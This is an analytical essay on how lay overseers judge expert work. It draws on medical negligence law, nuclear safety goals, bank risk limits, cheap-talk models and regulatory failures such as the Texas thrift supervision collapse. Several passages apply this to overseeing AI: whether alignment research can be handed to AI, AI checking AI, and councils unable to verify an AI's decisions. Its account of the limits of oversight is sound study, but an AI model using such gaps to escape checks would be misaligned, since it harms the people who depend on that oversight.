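Each side in a medical negligence case usually brings an expert, so courts have to deal with experts who disagree. In 1954 John Bolam, a patient at a London psychiatric hospital, had electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured both his hip sockets. Some doctors gave relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs too risky. Bolam sued, and in 1957 the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The jury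 found for the hospital.

Under the *Bolam* test, a court does not have to decide which experts are right, only whether the defendant's experts speak for a responsible group of doctors, even a minority. However, the test does not protect patients when the entire profession is wrong. In the 1980s, a doctor who gave flecainide to a heart-attack patient with irregular heartbeats would have passed it easily, although the drug made the patient more likely to die.

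*Bolitho* (1997) limited this deference. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had trouble breathing in hospital, and the doctor responsible for him did not come when a nurse called. Patrick later suffered cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, so the court had to decide whether not doing so would have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have used a tube, and three disagreed.

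The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a judge can reject expert opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis, though it expected this to be rare. It considered the experts' reasoning rather than simply counting them. The three had pointed out that Patrick seemed well between attacks and that the tube carried its own risks. The Lords found this reasonable, and his family lost.

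An American court had already gone much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors did not test for until she was 32. Experts on both sides agreed that doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington State Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless.

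The decision was brave, but the judges did not account for false positives. If the test wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy people, then for every real case of glaucoma among patients under 40, about 500 healthy people would need further examinations, and some might take eye drops for years. The doctors' custom may have been sensible, depending on how accurate the test was and how much harm the follow-up did.

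*Bolitho* seems a better model for lay overseers than *Helling*, in which the judges weighed the risks themselves. Under *Bolitho*, overseers can ask the experts how they weighed the risks, and overrule them if they have no sensible answer.

### Can a layman buy expert work?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), doubts that non-experts can reliably buy expert work. He was arguing against the idea that people could leave alignment research to AI. One of his examples is his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to make a simple app for tracking customers. The app was slow and buggy. His uncle could see that, but he couldn't tell a good programmer from a bad one beforehand, and he couldn't afford to keep paying for apps until he got one that worked well.

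Critics reply that this argument proves too much, because people routinely buy work they could not do themselves. No single person could design a modern airliner, yet airliners fly. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are right. A politician who knew nothing about rockets could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home, and could easily have told whether someone had won it.

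Wentworth answers that when people succeed in buying good expert work, they usually do so for some other reason. The product may be standard, like a simple will. Or other experts may notice bad work that customers miss, as doctors can often tell when a colleague's treatment makes no sense.

Much of this disagreement is about which part of the work needs checking. Wentworth's uncle could see that his app was slow, but he probably couldn't have seen whether it exposed his customers' addresses to thieves. Safety problems are often similarly hard for a layperson to see. Checking work can even be much harder than doing it, as it was for the buyers of rigged CDOs.

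Laymen can therefore buy expert work safely when they can see the result themselves, or when independent experts are willing to point out its faults. AI companies could have one system check another's work, but that would help only if the two tended to make different mistakes.

Wentworth advises people to learn more about a subject before they hand it over to experts. They may be able to do this on the job. The blogger yondonfu points out in *Supervising unreliable experts* that a supervisor who watches experts review each other's work, or try to break it, learns to recognise a good question. Daniel Ford, the economics graduate who cross-examined the head of the AEC's reactor development, seems to have learned reactor engineering in much this way.

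## Keeping value choices in lay hands

Few overseers can spend a year and a half learning reactor engineering, as Ford did. Many instead set the goals and the acceptable level of risk, and let the specialists decide how to meet them. The house buyer does this when she tells her surveyor that she can accept damp but not a wall that might fall down.

But somebody has to turn the aim into instructions without changing it. The experts' work may also contain value choices that nobody thought to refer back to the lay overseers.

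### How safe is safe enough?

In 1954 Congress told the AEC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the term. For three decades regulators judged plants safe enough without saying how much risk remained. After Three Mile Island, Kemeny's commission urged the NRC to state its aims. In August 1986 the commissioners adopted two goals in ordinary language, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk from other ways of generating electricity.

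They also set numerical targets. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

Nobody needs to understand reactors to have an opinion on 0.1 percent, and many in the industry thought 1 percent would do. But an engineer can't design a pump to 0.1 percent of a neighbour's other risks, so the NRC's staff needed limits on the plant itself. For prompt deaths, the limits line up like this:

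| What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|
| A neighbour's risk of prompt death | 0.1% of other accident risks, or about 1 in 2 million per year |
| A large release before neighbours can leave | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

A plant at the core damage limit also meets the release limit if its containment fails early in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. It then meets the goal for neighbours if a release has no more than a 5 percent chance of killing a given neighbour, since 5 percent of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 2 million.

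In practice, the NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts proposed the core damage figure in 1980, six years before the commissioners settled the goals that figure was supposed to serve. The committee also wrote the first draft of the goals, though it regarded setting them as mainly a social and political task. The commissioners consulted the public and changed the draft. But by 1990 they noted that the plants in a sample of risk studies were already safer than the health goals required, so in setting the goals they seem to have endorsed existing practice more than they changed it.

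NRC staff could not translate one of the commissioners' proposals into a workable standard. In 1986 the commissioners also suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commissioners let them drop the work. Both numbers had looked reasonable, and it took years of technical analysis to show that they reflected very different attitudes to risk.

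### What a bank is willing to lose

A bank board sets its aims in a *risk appetite statement*, which describes the kinds and amount of risk the bank will accept. In 2014 the OCC adopted standards under which the boards of large banks should approve such a statement at least once a year.

Suppose a bank has $20 billion of capital, and its directors are willing to lose $4 billion in a recession as bad as 2008. They need no mathematics to decide this. The managers then allot $1 billion of that loss to trading and turn it into a limit they can check every evening. If their risk staff think a terrible year would cost 20 times the one-day VaR, they set a VaR limit of $50 million. But if the right multiple is 60, the directors have accepted a trading loss of $3 billion without knowing it.

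The specialists can also change the meaning of a limit after the board has approved it, as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did with its new VaR model. A board can partly protect itself by setting its limit as the loss it would accept in a particular disaster. A director can then ask what the bank would lose if house prices fell by a third, and ask the same question next year even if the models have changed.

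### The patient's right to decide

Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman just over five feet tall, gave birth in Scotland in October 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and she faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk. The baby did get stuck, lost much of his oxygen supply for 12 minutes, and has cerebral palsy.

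McLellan thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small. She testified that if she told diabetic patients about the problem, they would all ask for caesareans, which she thought was not in their interests. The Scottish courts applied the *Bolam* test and found for the hospital's owners, because other responsible doctors would also have kept quiet. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

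The judges held that estimating the risks of each kind of birth takes medical skill, but that the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to make her aware of any *material* risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in her position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Whether a risk is material depends on more than its size. The judges cited an Australian case in which an operation threatened a woman's only good eye, so even a small chance of blindness mattered a great deal to her.

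Lady Hale wrote that McLellan's opinion of caesareans "does not look like a purely medical judgment". It looked to her like a belief that natural birth was morally better, and *Bolam* gives doctors no authority over that moral question. The UK Supreme Court added that doctors can't meet their duty by bombarding patients with technical detail. They have to explain the options well enough for the patient to choose.

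Eight years later, in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court limited what patients can choose from. A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who had chest pains, because she didn't consider them appropriate. The judges ruled that the *Bolam* test still determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives. Benyounes (2023) describes this as a duty to offer all "reasonable" options but not all "possible" ones. For example, if ten treatments are possible and a doctor, supported by a responsible body of medical opinion, thinks four are reasonable, she needs to discuss only those four.

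This is probably unavoidable, because no doctor has time to explain every treatment she has good reason to reject. But a doctor may reject a treatment because it rarely works or because she thinks its side effects aren't worth it, and the patient might weigh the side effects differently.

### Lay members of ethics committees

Montgomery was deciding about her own care, whereas the lay members of a research ethics committee speak for patients they will never meet and are usually outnumbered by scientists.

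The evidence suggests that lay members have modest influence on research ethics committees. Lidz and colleagues recorded committee meetings at leading American medical centres and reported in 2012 that community members took a smaller part in reviewing studies than other members did. Sengupta and Lo interviewed lay and unaffiliated members for a 2003 article. Most were positive about the work, but some had felt that the scientists didn't respect them, and many wanted more training. They often saw it as their job to make sure volunteers could understand the consent form.

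Committees have not done this job very well. Also in 2003, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues examined the sample consent wording that committees at American medical schools gave to researchers. Among the schools that had set a maximum reading level, only 8 percent met their own standard, and the text was on average nearly three school grades too hard. A lay member can check reading level without scientific training, so the problem may be that one or two lay people can't get a committee to act.

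Recordings of meetings may understate what lay members achieve, because a researcher who expects a retired teacher to read the form may write it more clearly from the start. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving some committees more lay members and comparing their decisions.

### Value choices inside technical settings

McLellan also made a value choice in how she used an ultrasound estimate. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. Her estimate was 3.9 kilograms, with a 10 percent margin of error. She ignored the margin because allowing for it would have meant caesareans for nearly all diabetic women. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. A patient who heard only that the estimate was below the threshold would not have known that her doctor had already weighed vaginal birth against caesarean.

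The choice of cutoff for VaR is similar. The trader's rare $1 billion loss doesn't show up at the usual 99 percent cutoff, but at 99.95 percent the trader's VaR would be $1 billion. The cutoff reflects how much the bank cares about rare disasters, yet a director may see it only in a footnote to the risk report.

How strict the NRC's goals are depends on which harms the commissioners count and where. They first proposed averaging the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and later reduced the distance to ten. A 50-mile circle has 25 times the area of a ten-mile circle, so if people lived evenly across it and all the harm fell within ten miles, averaging over the larger circle would make the risk look 25 times smaller. This seemingly technical change therefore made the goal considerably stricter.

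Because the goals limit the average neighbour's risk, they are the same for a plant with 100 neighbours as for one with 100,000. The advisory committee's 1980 draft gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in one accident would have counted as about 4,000. The commissioners left this weighting out of the final goals.

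The goals also left out contaminated land. At Fukushima radiation killed nobody promptly, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. In 2000 NRC staff had advised against a separate goal for contamination, partly because their tools for predicting it were weak. After Fukushima the commissioners reconsidered the question and decided in 2013 that economic harm should not have the same regulatory standing as harm to health. That decision is debatable, but the people with the authority to make it did so openly, which is better than leaving a harm out of the goals because it is hard to calculate.

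The conclusions of a drug trial depend heavily on its *endpoint*, the result that researchers choose to measure. In 2008 the FDA approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer, mainly because of a trial in which it roughly doubled the time before the disease got worse, from about six months to twelve. Patients on the drug did not live significantly longer. After further trials found smaller delays, the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011, while European regulators continued to allow the drug with one type of chemotherapy. Statisticians can estimate the delay and the side effects, but they can't say how many months without tumour growth would justify those side effects if the patient lives no longer.

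### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists make value choices whenever they decide that the evidence is strong enough. If she is right, an overseer who found all these settings still couldn't take back every value choice. Her argument builds on work from the 1950s and is known as the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

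Suppose a scientist has to tell a regulator whether a chemical is dangerous, and thinks there is a probability p that it is. A false alarm would do harm F and a missed danger would do harm M. Calling the chemical dangerous does less expected harm if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, a scientist should call something dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous is above 50 percent. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent. The evidence determines the probability, but it can't determine how bad each mistake is, so two scientists who agree on all the facts can properly give opposite answers.

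Richard Jeffrey defended value-free science in 1956 by arguing that the scientist should report p and let the regulator choose the threshold. Douglas replies that scientists face similar choices much earlier in a study. Her main example is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it, and routinely calling doubtful slides cancer makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely. These decisions affect p before the scientist reports it.

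Douglas argues that scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but must never treat values as evidence. A pathologist breaks this rule if she calls a slide cancerous because she wants dioxin banned.

Gregor Betz defended value-free advice in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge. The pathologist could report 18 clear tumours and nine doubtful ones, and let the regulator see what follows from a count of 18 and from a count of 27. If the regulator would make the same decision either way, the pathologist's values don't matter. If the two counts would lead to different decisions, the regulator has a value choice to make.

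This works well for a few large uncertainties. But a study with twenty either-or choices has about a million possible combinations, and somebody has to decide which ones the regulator sees. Value-free advice therefore seems a good aim for the choices that change the answer most, though the overseer still relies on the experts to identify those choices.

### Explaining the work to outsiders

Making experts explain their decisions to the public may be justified if they can't remove every value choice from their work, but Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that it can make the work worse. Experts often have reasons that outsiders can't assess. A good paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill without being able to say exactly how she knows. If she must always give reasons that a layman would accept, she will be under pressure to act only when she has such reasons.

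Nguyen says experts may respond to this pressure by inventing acceptable reasons for what they would have done anyway, avoiding decisions they can't justify in public, or coming to care mainly about the public measure. Charities cut their office costs to improve their ratings, sometimes so far that they couldn't work properly. When members of Congress suspected America's public arts agency of favouritism, they criticised it for funding plays that sold few tickets, because they could judge ticket sales. The four-hour target put doctors at Mid Staffordshire under similar pressure.

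Nguyen accepts that the public often has good reason to be suspicious and that transparency is sometimes necessary. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, turned to cost-benefit analysis because members of Congress kept accusing it of choosing projects as political favours. Its engineers lost some freedom to weigh things that are hard to price, but without it outsiders could not have told good judgment from favouritism.

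One reply is that overseers can ask for less than a full public justification. Metzen's *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* distinguishes between disclosing information, explaining it so that a particular audience can follow it, and having to answer that audience's criticism. An overseer could ask a surgeon to explain publicly what she is trying to achieve for her patients, and have other surgeons judge how she operates. This allows for skills she can't put into words, but it won't satisfy anyone who distrusts the whole profession.

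Secrecy has drawbacks too. The philosopher Stephen John argues that experts may sometimes do better to leave out complications that would mislead a lay audience. Moore (2018) objects that this works only while the audience trusts the experts and doesn't know what they are doing. McLellan kept silent to steer her patients towards the choice she thought best for them, and seven judges later examined her reasons.

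### Authority over values when AI knows more

Some researchers expect the division of labour to continue after AI overtakes people technically. They argue that people will remain the authority on human values because a value counts as human only if people hold it. An AI system might learn to predict a committee's decisions, perhaps better than its members could. That would not give it the right to make those decisions, just as a surveyor who knows a house buyer well enough to predict that she will turn a house down has no right to turn it down for her.

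*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes a common version of this arrangement, in which the AI system makes a prediction and a person decides how much weight to give it. The paper also cites evidence that people rely on such predictions too much in some cases and too little in others, and are bad at judging the predictions' accuracy. Publishing how a system works may not help citizens much, because they still depend on experts, as Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency*.

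Someone can have the final say over an aim and still be unable to tell whether a decision serves it. The nuclear commissioners had this problem with ordinary engineers. Two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, have the same owner and basic design. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that analysts first calculated an accident to be about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated it to be only twice as likely. The commissioners could decide how much risk was acceptable, but that didn't help them judge which calculation was right.

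Suppose a city council tells an AI system to run the ambulance service so that as few people as possible die, and the system closes a station. Every councillor supports the aim, but none of them can check the traffic and demand forecasts needed to judge whether the closure serves it. If the system is wrong and deaths rise from an average of 100 a year to 110, the council will need about four years of figures to distinguish the rise from chance, by which time about 40 more people will have died.

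## Whether oversight capacity faded or failed at once

The councillors in that example would struggle to say when they lost the ability to judge their ambulance service, or whether they ever had it. People who ask whether oversight fades or collapses may mean any of three events: an overseer loses the ability to detect serious errors, somebody discovers the loss, or people get hurt. Each can happen slowly or suddenly, and they can happen years apart.

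A smoke alarm, for example, can lose power gradually as its battery runs down over two years, or all at once when a tenant takes the battery out to use in a torch. The house looks the same either way. The owner may discover the problem by pressing the test button, or when a fire breaks out and the alarm doesn't sound. The fire is sudden in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the alarm lost power gradually or all at once.

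If an overseer's capacity fades gradually, regular testing should reveal the decline in time to respond. If it can vanish in a month, protecting what it depends on, such as staff and budgets, may be more useful.

### What an expert can credibly tell an overseer

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard economic model of an expert who advises a less informed decision-maker. The expert knows the facts, wants a slightly different outcome than the decision-maker does, and can say anything without penalty.

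Suppose a hospital board sets the budget of its engineering department. The department needs somewhere between $0 and $1 million, with every amount equally likely, and only its head knows how much. The board wants the budget to match the need, while the head wants $100,000 more than the need. In the model's notation, with amounts in millions of dollars, the need is θ, the budget is a and her bias is b = 0.1. The board's loss is (θ − a)² and hers is (θ + b − a)².

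If the board believed her figures, she would add $100,000 to each. If it subtracted $100,000 to compensate, she would add $200,000, and so on. So the board can't rely on exact figures, but it can believe her if she says only whether the need is low or high. It gives her $150,000 for "low" and $650,000 for "high". When the true need is $300,000, she would like $400,000, which is equally far from both budgets. Below $300,000 she prefers the smaller budget and above it the larger one, so she has no reason to lie. In general the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b.

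A less biased expert can credibly make finer distinctions:

| Expert's bias (b) | Extra money she wants | Messages the board can believe | Board's mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any exact figure | 0 | None |
| 0.05 | $50,000 | 3 | 0.016 | $126,000 |
| 0.10 | $100,000 | 2 | 0.031 | $176,000 |
| 0.25 or more | $250,000 or more | None of any use | 0.083 | $289,000 |

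The number of useful messages falls in steps, which looks like sudden failure. But the board's error rises smoothly. With N messages, which are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, the error is:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The third message disappears when b reaches 1/12, or about 0.083. At that point the error is 0.028 with either two messages or three. As b approaches 0.25, the boundary between "low" and "high" moves towards zero, so the expert says "low" less and less often. By the time she stops altogether, losing that message barely increases the board's error. The number of kinds of report the board receives therefore drops suddenly, while its error rises steadily.

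The bias at which useful communication ends also depends on details of the model. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, assumed that messages sometimes get garbled. If a board knows that a low figure may be a clerical error, it will give a bit more money than it otherwise would, which suits the expert and makes her more willing to report a low need. Some useful communication can therefore survive at any bias up to 0.5.

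In the basic model, information is lost because interests conflict, not because the board knows less than the expert. In every row of the table, the expert knows everything about the department's needs and the board knows nothing, yet the board makes no mistakes when their interests match (b = 0). By this reasoning, directors who know nothing about transplants can safely rely on a surgeon who wants exactly what they want.

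That is too optimistic for most real overseers, because the model assumes that the board knows how biased the expert is and that the expert is never wrong. A wide knowledge gap makes both assumptions harder to check. But giving the board some knowledge of its own may help less than it seems. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) found that the expert's messages can become less informative when the decision-maker has independent information.

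### Overloaded overseers

The board in the hospital example has plenty of time to listen, unlike the superiors in Aghion and Tirole's model, who are overloaded and rubber-stamp proposals. Aghion and Tirole argue that even the best-designed organisation overloads its superiors to some extent, because subordinates work harder on a proposal if they expect it to be accepted. An overseer who looked into everything might therefore get worse proposals.

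Whether a growing workload erodes oversight gradually or suddenly depends on how the overseer divides its time. Suppose a regulator has 100 hours a month and needs 10 hours to understand a case, so it can understand 10 cases a month. If it concentrates on 10 cases as the caseload grows, the share it understands falls gradually, to half at 20 cases and a quarter at 40. If it instead divides its time equally among all cases, an eleventh case leaves about nine hours for each, which is too little to understand any of them.

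Real cases don't have such a sharp minimum, but fairness and legal deadlines push regulators to spread their time evenly across cases. If the AEC's reviewers responded to their growing caseload in the late 1960s by reading every application more quickly, they may have lost more oversight capacity than the extra work alone would explain.

The cases can also become harder to oversee. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, McCarty (2014) discusses the debate over financial reform after 2008, when some reformers wanted to restructure the whole industry instead of supervising it better. He argues that regulators in complex fields struggle to develop their own knowledge and come to depend on the companies they regulate for it, so policy drifts towards what those companies want.

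Under Crawford and Sobel's model, if a regulator gradually adopts the outlook of the banks it supervises, the conflict between them shrinks, so the bankers can be more candid and the regulator becomes better informed. It also becomes less useful to the public, because it no longer objects to what it learns. A captured regulator could therefore honestly report that it had never known more about the industry or had better relations with it.

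### Debt that nobody examines

These models mostly describe gradual decline. Economists also have a theory of sudden change, in which people start out ignorant by choice. Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, argue that short-term debt works best when nobody has a reason to investigate what backs it. Buyers hesitate when they suspect that the seller knows more, so trade is easier when both sides know equally little.

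Suppose a security pays $100 unless the mortgages behind it fail, in which case it pays $50. The chance of failure is 1 percent, so the security is worth $99.50. Investigating the mortgages costs $1 and saves a buyer about $49.50 one time in a hundred, by preventing a bad purchase. The average saving is only about 50 cents, so nobody investigates.

Then bad news about house prices raises the chance of failure to 3 percent. The security is still worth $98.50, but investigating now saves a buyer about $1.46 on average, more than it costs. A seller who doesn't know which of his securities are bad worries that buyers will find out, take the good ones and leave him with the rest. To make investigation pointless again, he must cut the price to $83.33. He could instead let buyers investigate and accept that they will refuse the bad securities, but a bank that has to repay depositors that afternoon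 may not be able to risk it.

| Chance of failure | What the security is worth | Price at which nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99.50 | $99.50 |
| 2% | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| 3% | $98.50 | $83.33 |
| 4% | $98.00 | $75.00 |

The first percentage point of extra risk costs the seller 50 cents, and the next costs over $15. In this simple example, the price falls steeply once the risk passes about 2 percent. In the fuller model of Dang and colleagues, the collapse in trade is "a discontinuous event". The theory also explains why the market is so quiet beforehand. Nobody is producing information that might cause alarm.

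This failure differs from the AEC's overload because buyers never lose their ability to judge mortgages. They could have judged them all along for $1 but had no reason to, and the crisis begins when they start looking.

*Collateral Crises*, by Gorton and Ordoñez, adds a gradual loss of information to this account. As long as nobody checks collateral, what lenders know about it goes out of date, so borrowers with bad collateral can get loans too. That produces a boom, and a larger crash if lenders later start checking. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *A good paper and model of (part of) the financial crisis* (2012), Gorton and Ordoñez conclude that a planner acting for society would check more often than lenders do, but would not always eliminate the fragility, because the boom is valuable too.

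In *The Information View of Financial Crises*, a survey of research, Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020) looked for evidence of three predictions of the theory. The first is that lenders respond to trouble by demanding more collateral or lending less, not only by charging more. The second is that some short-term debt suddenly becomes worth investigating in a crisis, and the third is that money markets are opaque on purpose. These predictions fit the events of 2007 fairly well, though other theories of bank runs also make some of them.

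The theory implies that if a bank's lay directors are reassured because nobody else is worried about its securities, they are relying on people who haven't examined those securities. But publishing an unfinished investigation could start the kind of run that confidential bank examinations are meant to prevent.

### Years of warnings

The sociologist Barry Turner came to a similar view in the 1970s after studying 84 British accident reports. He concluded that disasters usually have an *incubation period*, when events that contradict people's beliefs about the danger accumulate but nobody notices them or puts them together. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. In 1963, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

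In her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* to describe how people notice warnings but get used to them. The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were not supposed to erode at all. Engineers first found damage after a flight in November 1981. The shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage, decided that the joint had enough margin, and accepted similar damage on later flights, with each decision making the next one easier. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

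Vaughan expected to find managers breaking the rules, but they had mostly followed them. A rule that compares each result only with the last one can allow almost any change, as long as it happens gradually. If an inspector asks questions only when a leak has grown by more than 20 percent in a year, a leak that grows by 15 percent a year will never prompt a question, although it will be four times as large after ten years. The filters at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which clogged more and more often, are an example.

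Most of the failures in finance, nuclear power and medicine had a period like this:

| Case | First missed warning | Discovery | Interval | How fast the harm came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgage lending | September 2004: the FBI warns of a mortgage-fraud "epidemic" | August 2007: credit markets seize up | 3 years | Over about two years, worst in a few weeks |
| JPMorgan's London traders | January 2012: the portfolio exceeds its VaR limits | May 2012: the bank announces losses | 4 months | Over a few months |
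| Silicon Valley Bank | November 2021: examiners send six findings on liquidity | March 2023: depositors run | 16 months | Two days |
| Three Mile Island | September 1977: similar incident at Davis-Besse | March 1979: the core melts | 18 months | Hours |
| Davis-Besse reactor lid | About 1999: filters start to clog | March 2002: workers find the hole | About 3 years | No accident |
| Fukushima | 2006: the operator and regulator know of the flood risk | March 2011: the tsunami strikes | About 5 years | Days |
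| Children's heart surgery at Bristol | 1986: a Welsh professor criticises the unit | 1995: outside experts review it | About 9 years | Over years |
| Harold Shipman | March 1998: Linda Reynolds tells the coroner | September 1998: police arrest him | 6 months | Over two decades |
| Mid Staffordshire | April 2007: Dr Foster publishes a high death ratio | March 2009: the regulator's report | 2 years | Over years |

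The median interval is about two years. In finance and nuclear power, the harm tended to come quickly once it started. In medicine it came one patient at a time, so earlier discovery would have saved many of the victims. At Silicon Valley Bank, it was still early enough in principle the day before the run, but too late two days into it.

A long interval shows only that discovery was late, not that the overseer's capacity was fading. To tell whether capacity declined, one would have to know what the overseer could have detected earlier. Bristol's board had no tradition of looking at the results of operations, so it seems never to have had much capacity. The same goes for the health authorities responsible for Shipman, and largely for Japan's nuclear regulator.

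The clearest case of real decline is the AEC in the 1960s. As reactors outgrew their containment buildings, safety depended more on calculations that were harder to check, and each reviewer had less time for them. Nobody at the AEC had become less competent, but a reviewer who did the same work in 1968 as in 1960 would have caught a smaller share of the errors that could endanger the public.

Something similar probably happened in finance. Credit ratings were a reasonable guide to bonds, and overseers kept using them as banks moved from bonds to CDOs and then to CDOs made of other CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that the vulnerabilities behind the crisis were "years in the making", and that regulators did not clearly understand the system they oversaw, "particularly as it had evolved" shortly before the crisis. Regulators believed that banks had spread their risks widely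 when the risks had become concentrated.

Official ratings made the banks' decline look more sudden than it was. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, regulators kept rating troubled institutions as sound and often downgraded them just before they collapsed. In March 2008, days before Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC's chairman still said he was comfortable with the capital of the big investment banks. The Treasury did not understand how weak the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were until August, a few weeks before it took them over. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out how Lehman's derivatives might affect other firms.

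The Commission also concluded that regulators had plenty of power to act and chose not to use it. If that is right, some of the apparent loss of oversight capacity was a loss of willingness to use it. A regulator can remain fully able to detect errors and still fail because nobody wants to upset a profitable industry.

### Two supervisors for 500 savings banks

The evidence for sudden loss so far is theoretical, but economists have carefully studied one real case in which an overseer lost most of its capacity in a single month.

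In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home loans. The bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texans had wanted it in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas had powerful allies in Congress. After their influence waned, the national board approved the move, mainly because Dallas had a better airport. The bank moved within months, in September 1983.

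The bank's president had warned that he needed to keep his staff, because people with the skills to supervise thrifts were hard to find. But the relocation packages were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its head. Most of those who stayed were clerical workers or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors to watch almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

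*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses the move as a natural experiment. The affected thrifts were not selected for being risky or badly run, and the federally chartered ones faced the same rules as those elsewhere. The loss of supervisors was therefore the most likely reason for any change in their behavior after September 1983.

The district still had examiners, who worked for the national board in Washington. But they mostly checked whether a thrift's accounts complied with the regulations. They had no authority to question the value of a loan or to make a thrift fix anything, which was the supervisors' job. The move disrupted the examiners too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and many of the rest took part of a day instead of several days.

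Thrifts in the five states then moved into riskier property lending, such as loans to developers. By the end of 1985, they had put an extra 7 percent of their assets into such loans compared with thrifts in other districts. Thrifts at the time had capital of only about 3.5 percent of their assets on average, so a typical thrift that lost half the money in those extra loans would have lost all its capital.

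Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Neither state had much oil, which suggests that the oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana does not explain the pattern. Commercial banks in the five states, which had the same local economy but a different supervisor, showed no such increase in risk. In an earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), Kandrac and Schlusche also paired each of the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts with a similar one elsewhere and got much the same result.

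So the capacity for oversight disappeared in a month, while the danger built up over two years, which is the reverse of the usual story about 2008. Anyone who worked there could see at once that the supervisors were gone, but not how large the risk was.

The national board discovered the problems in early 1986, when it borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for a six-week inspection campaign. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. The campaign and its aftermath produced more than 500 criminal referrals, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing. The borrowed staff knew nothing about the local thrifts when they arrived, so an overseer can apparently regain some of its capacity quickly. But this worked because other districts could supply trained staff.

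It came too late for many of the thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) report in the published version of *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that weaker oversight made thrifts more likely to fail and delayed the closing of those already insolvent. Both effects raised the cost of the failures to the government's insurance fund, and so to taxpayers.

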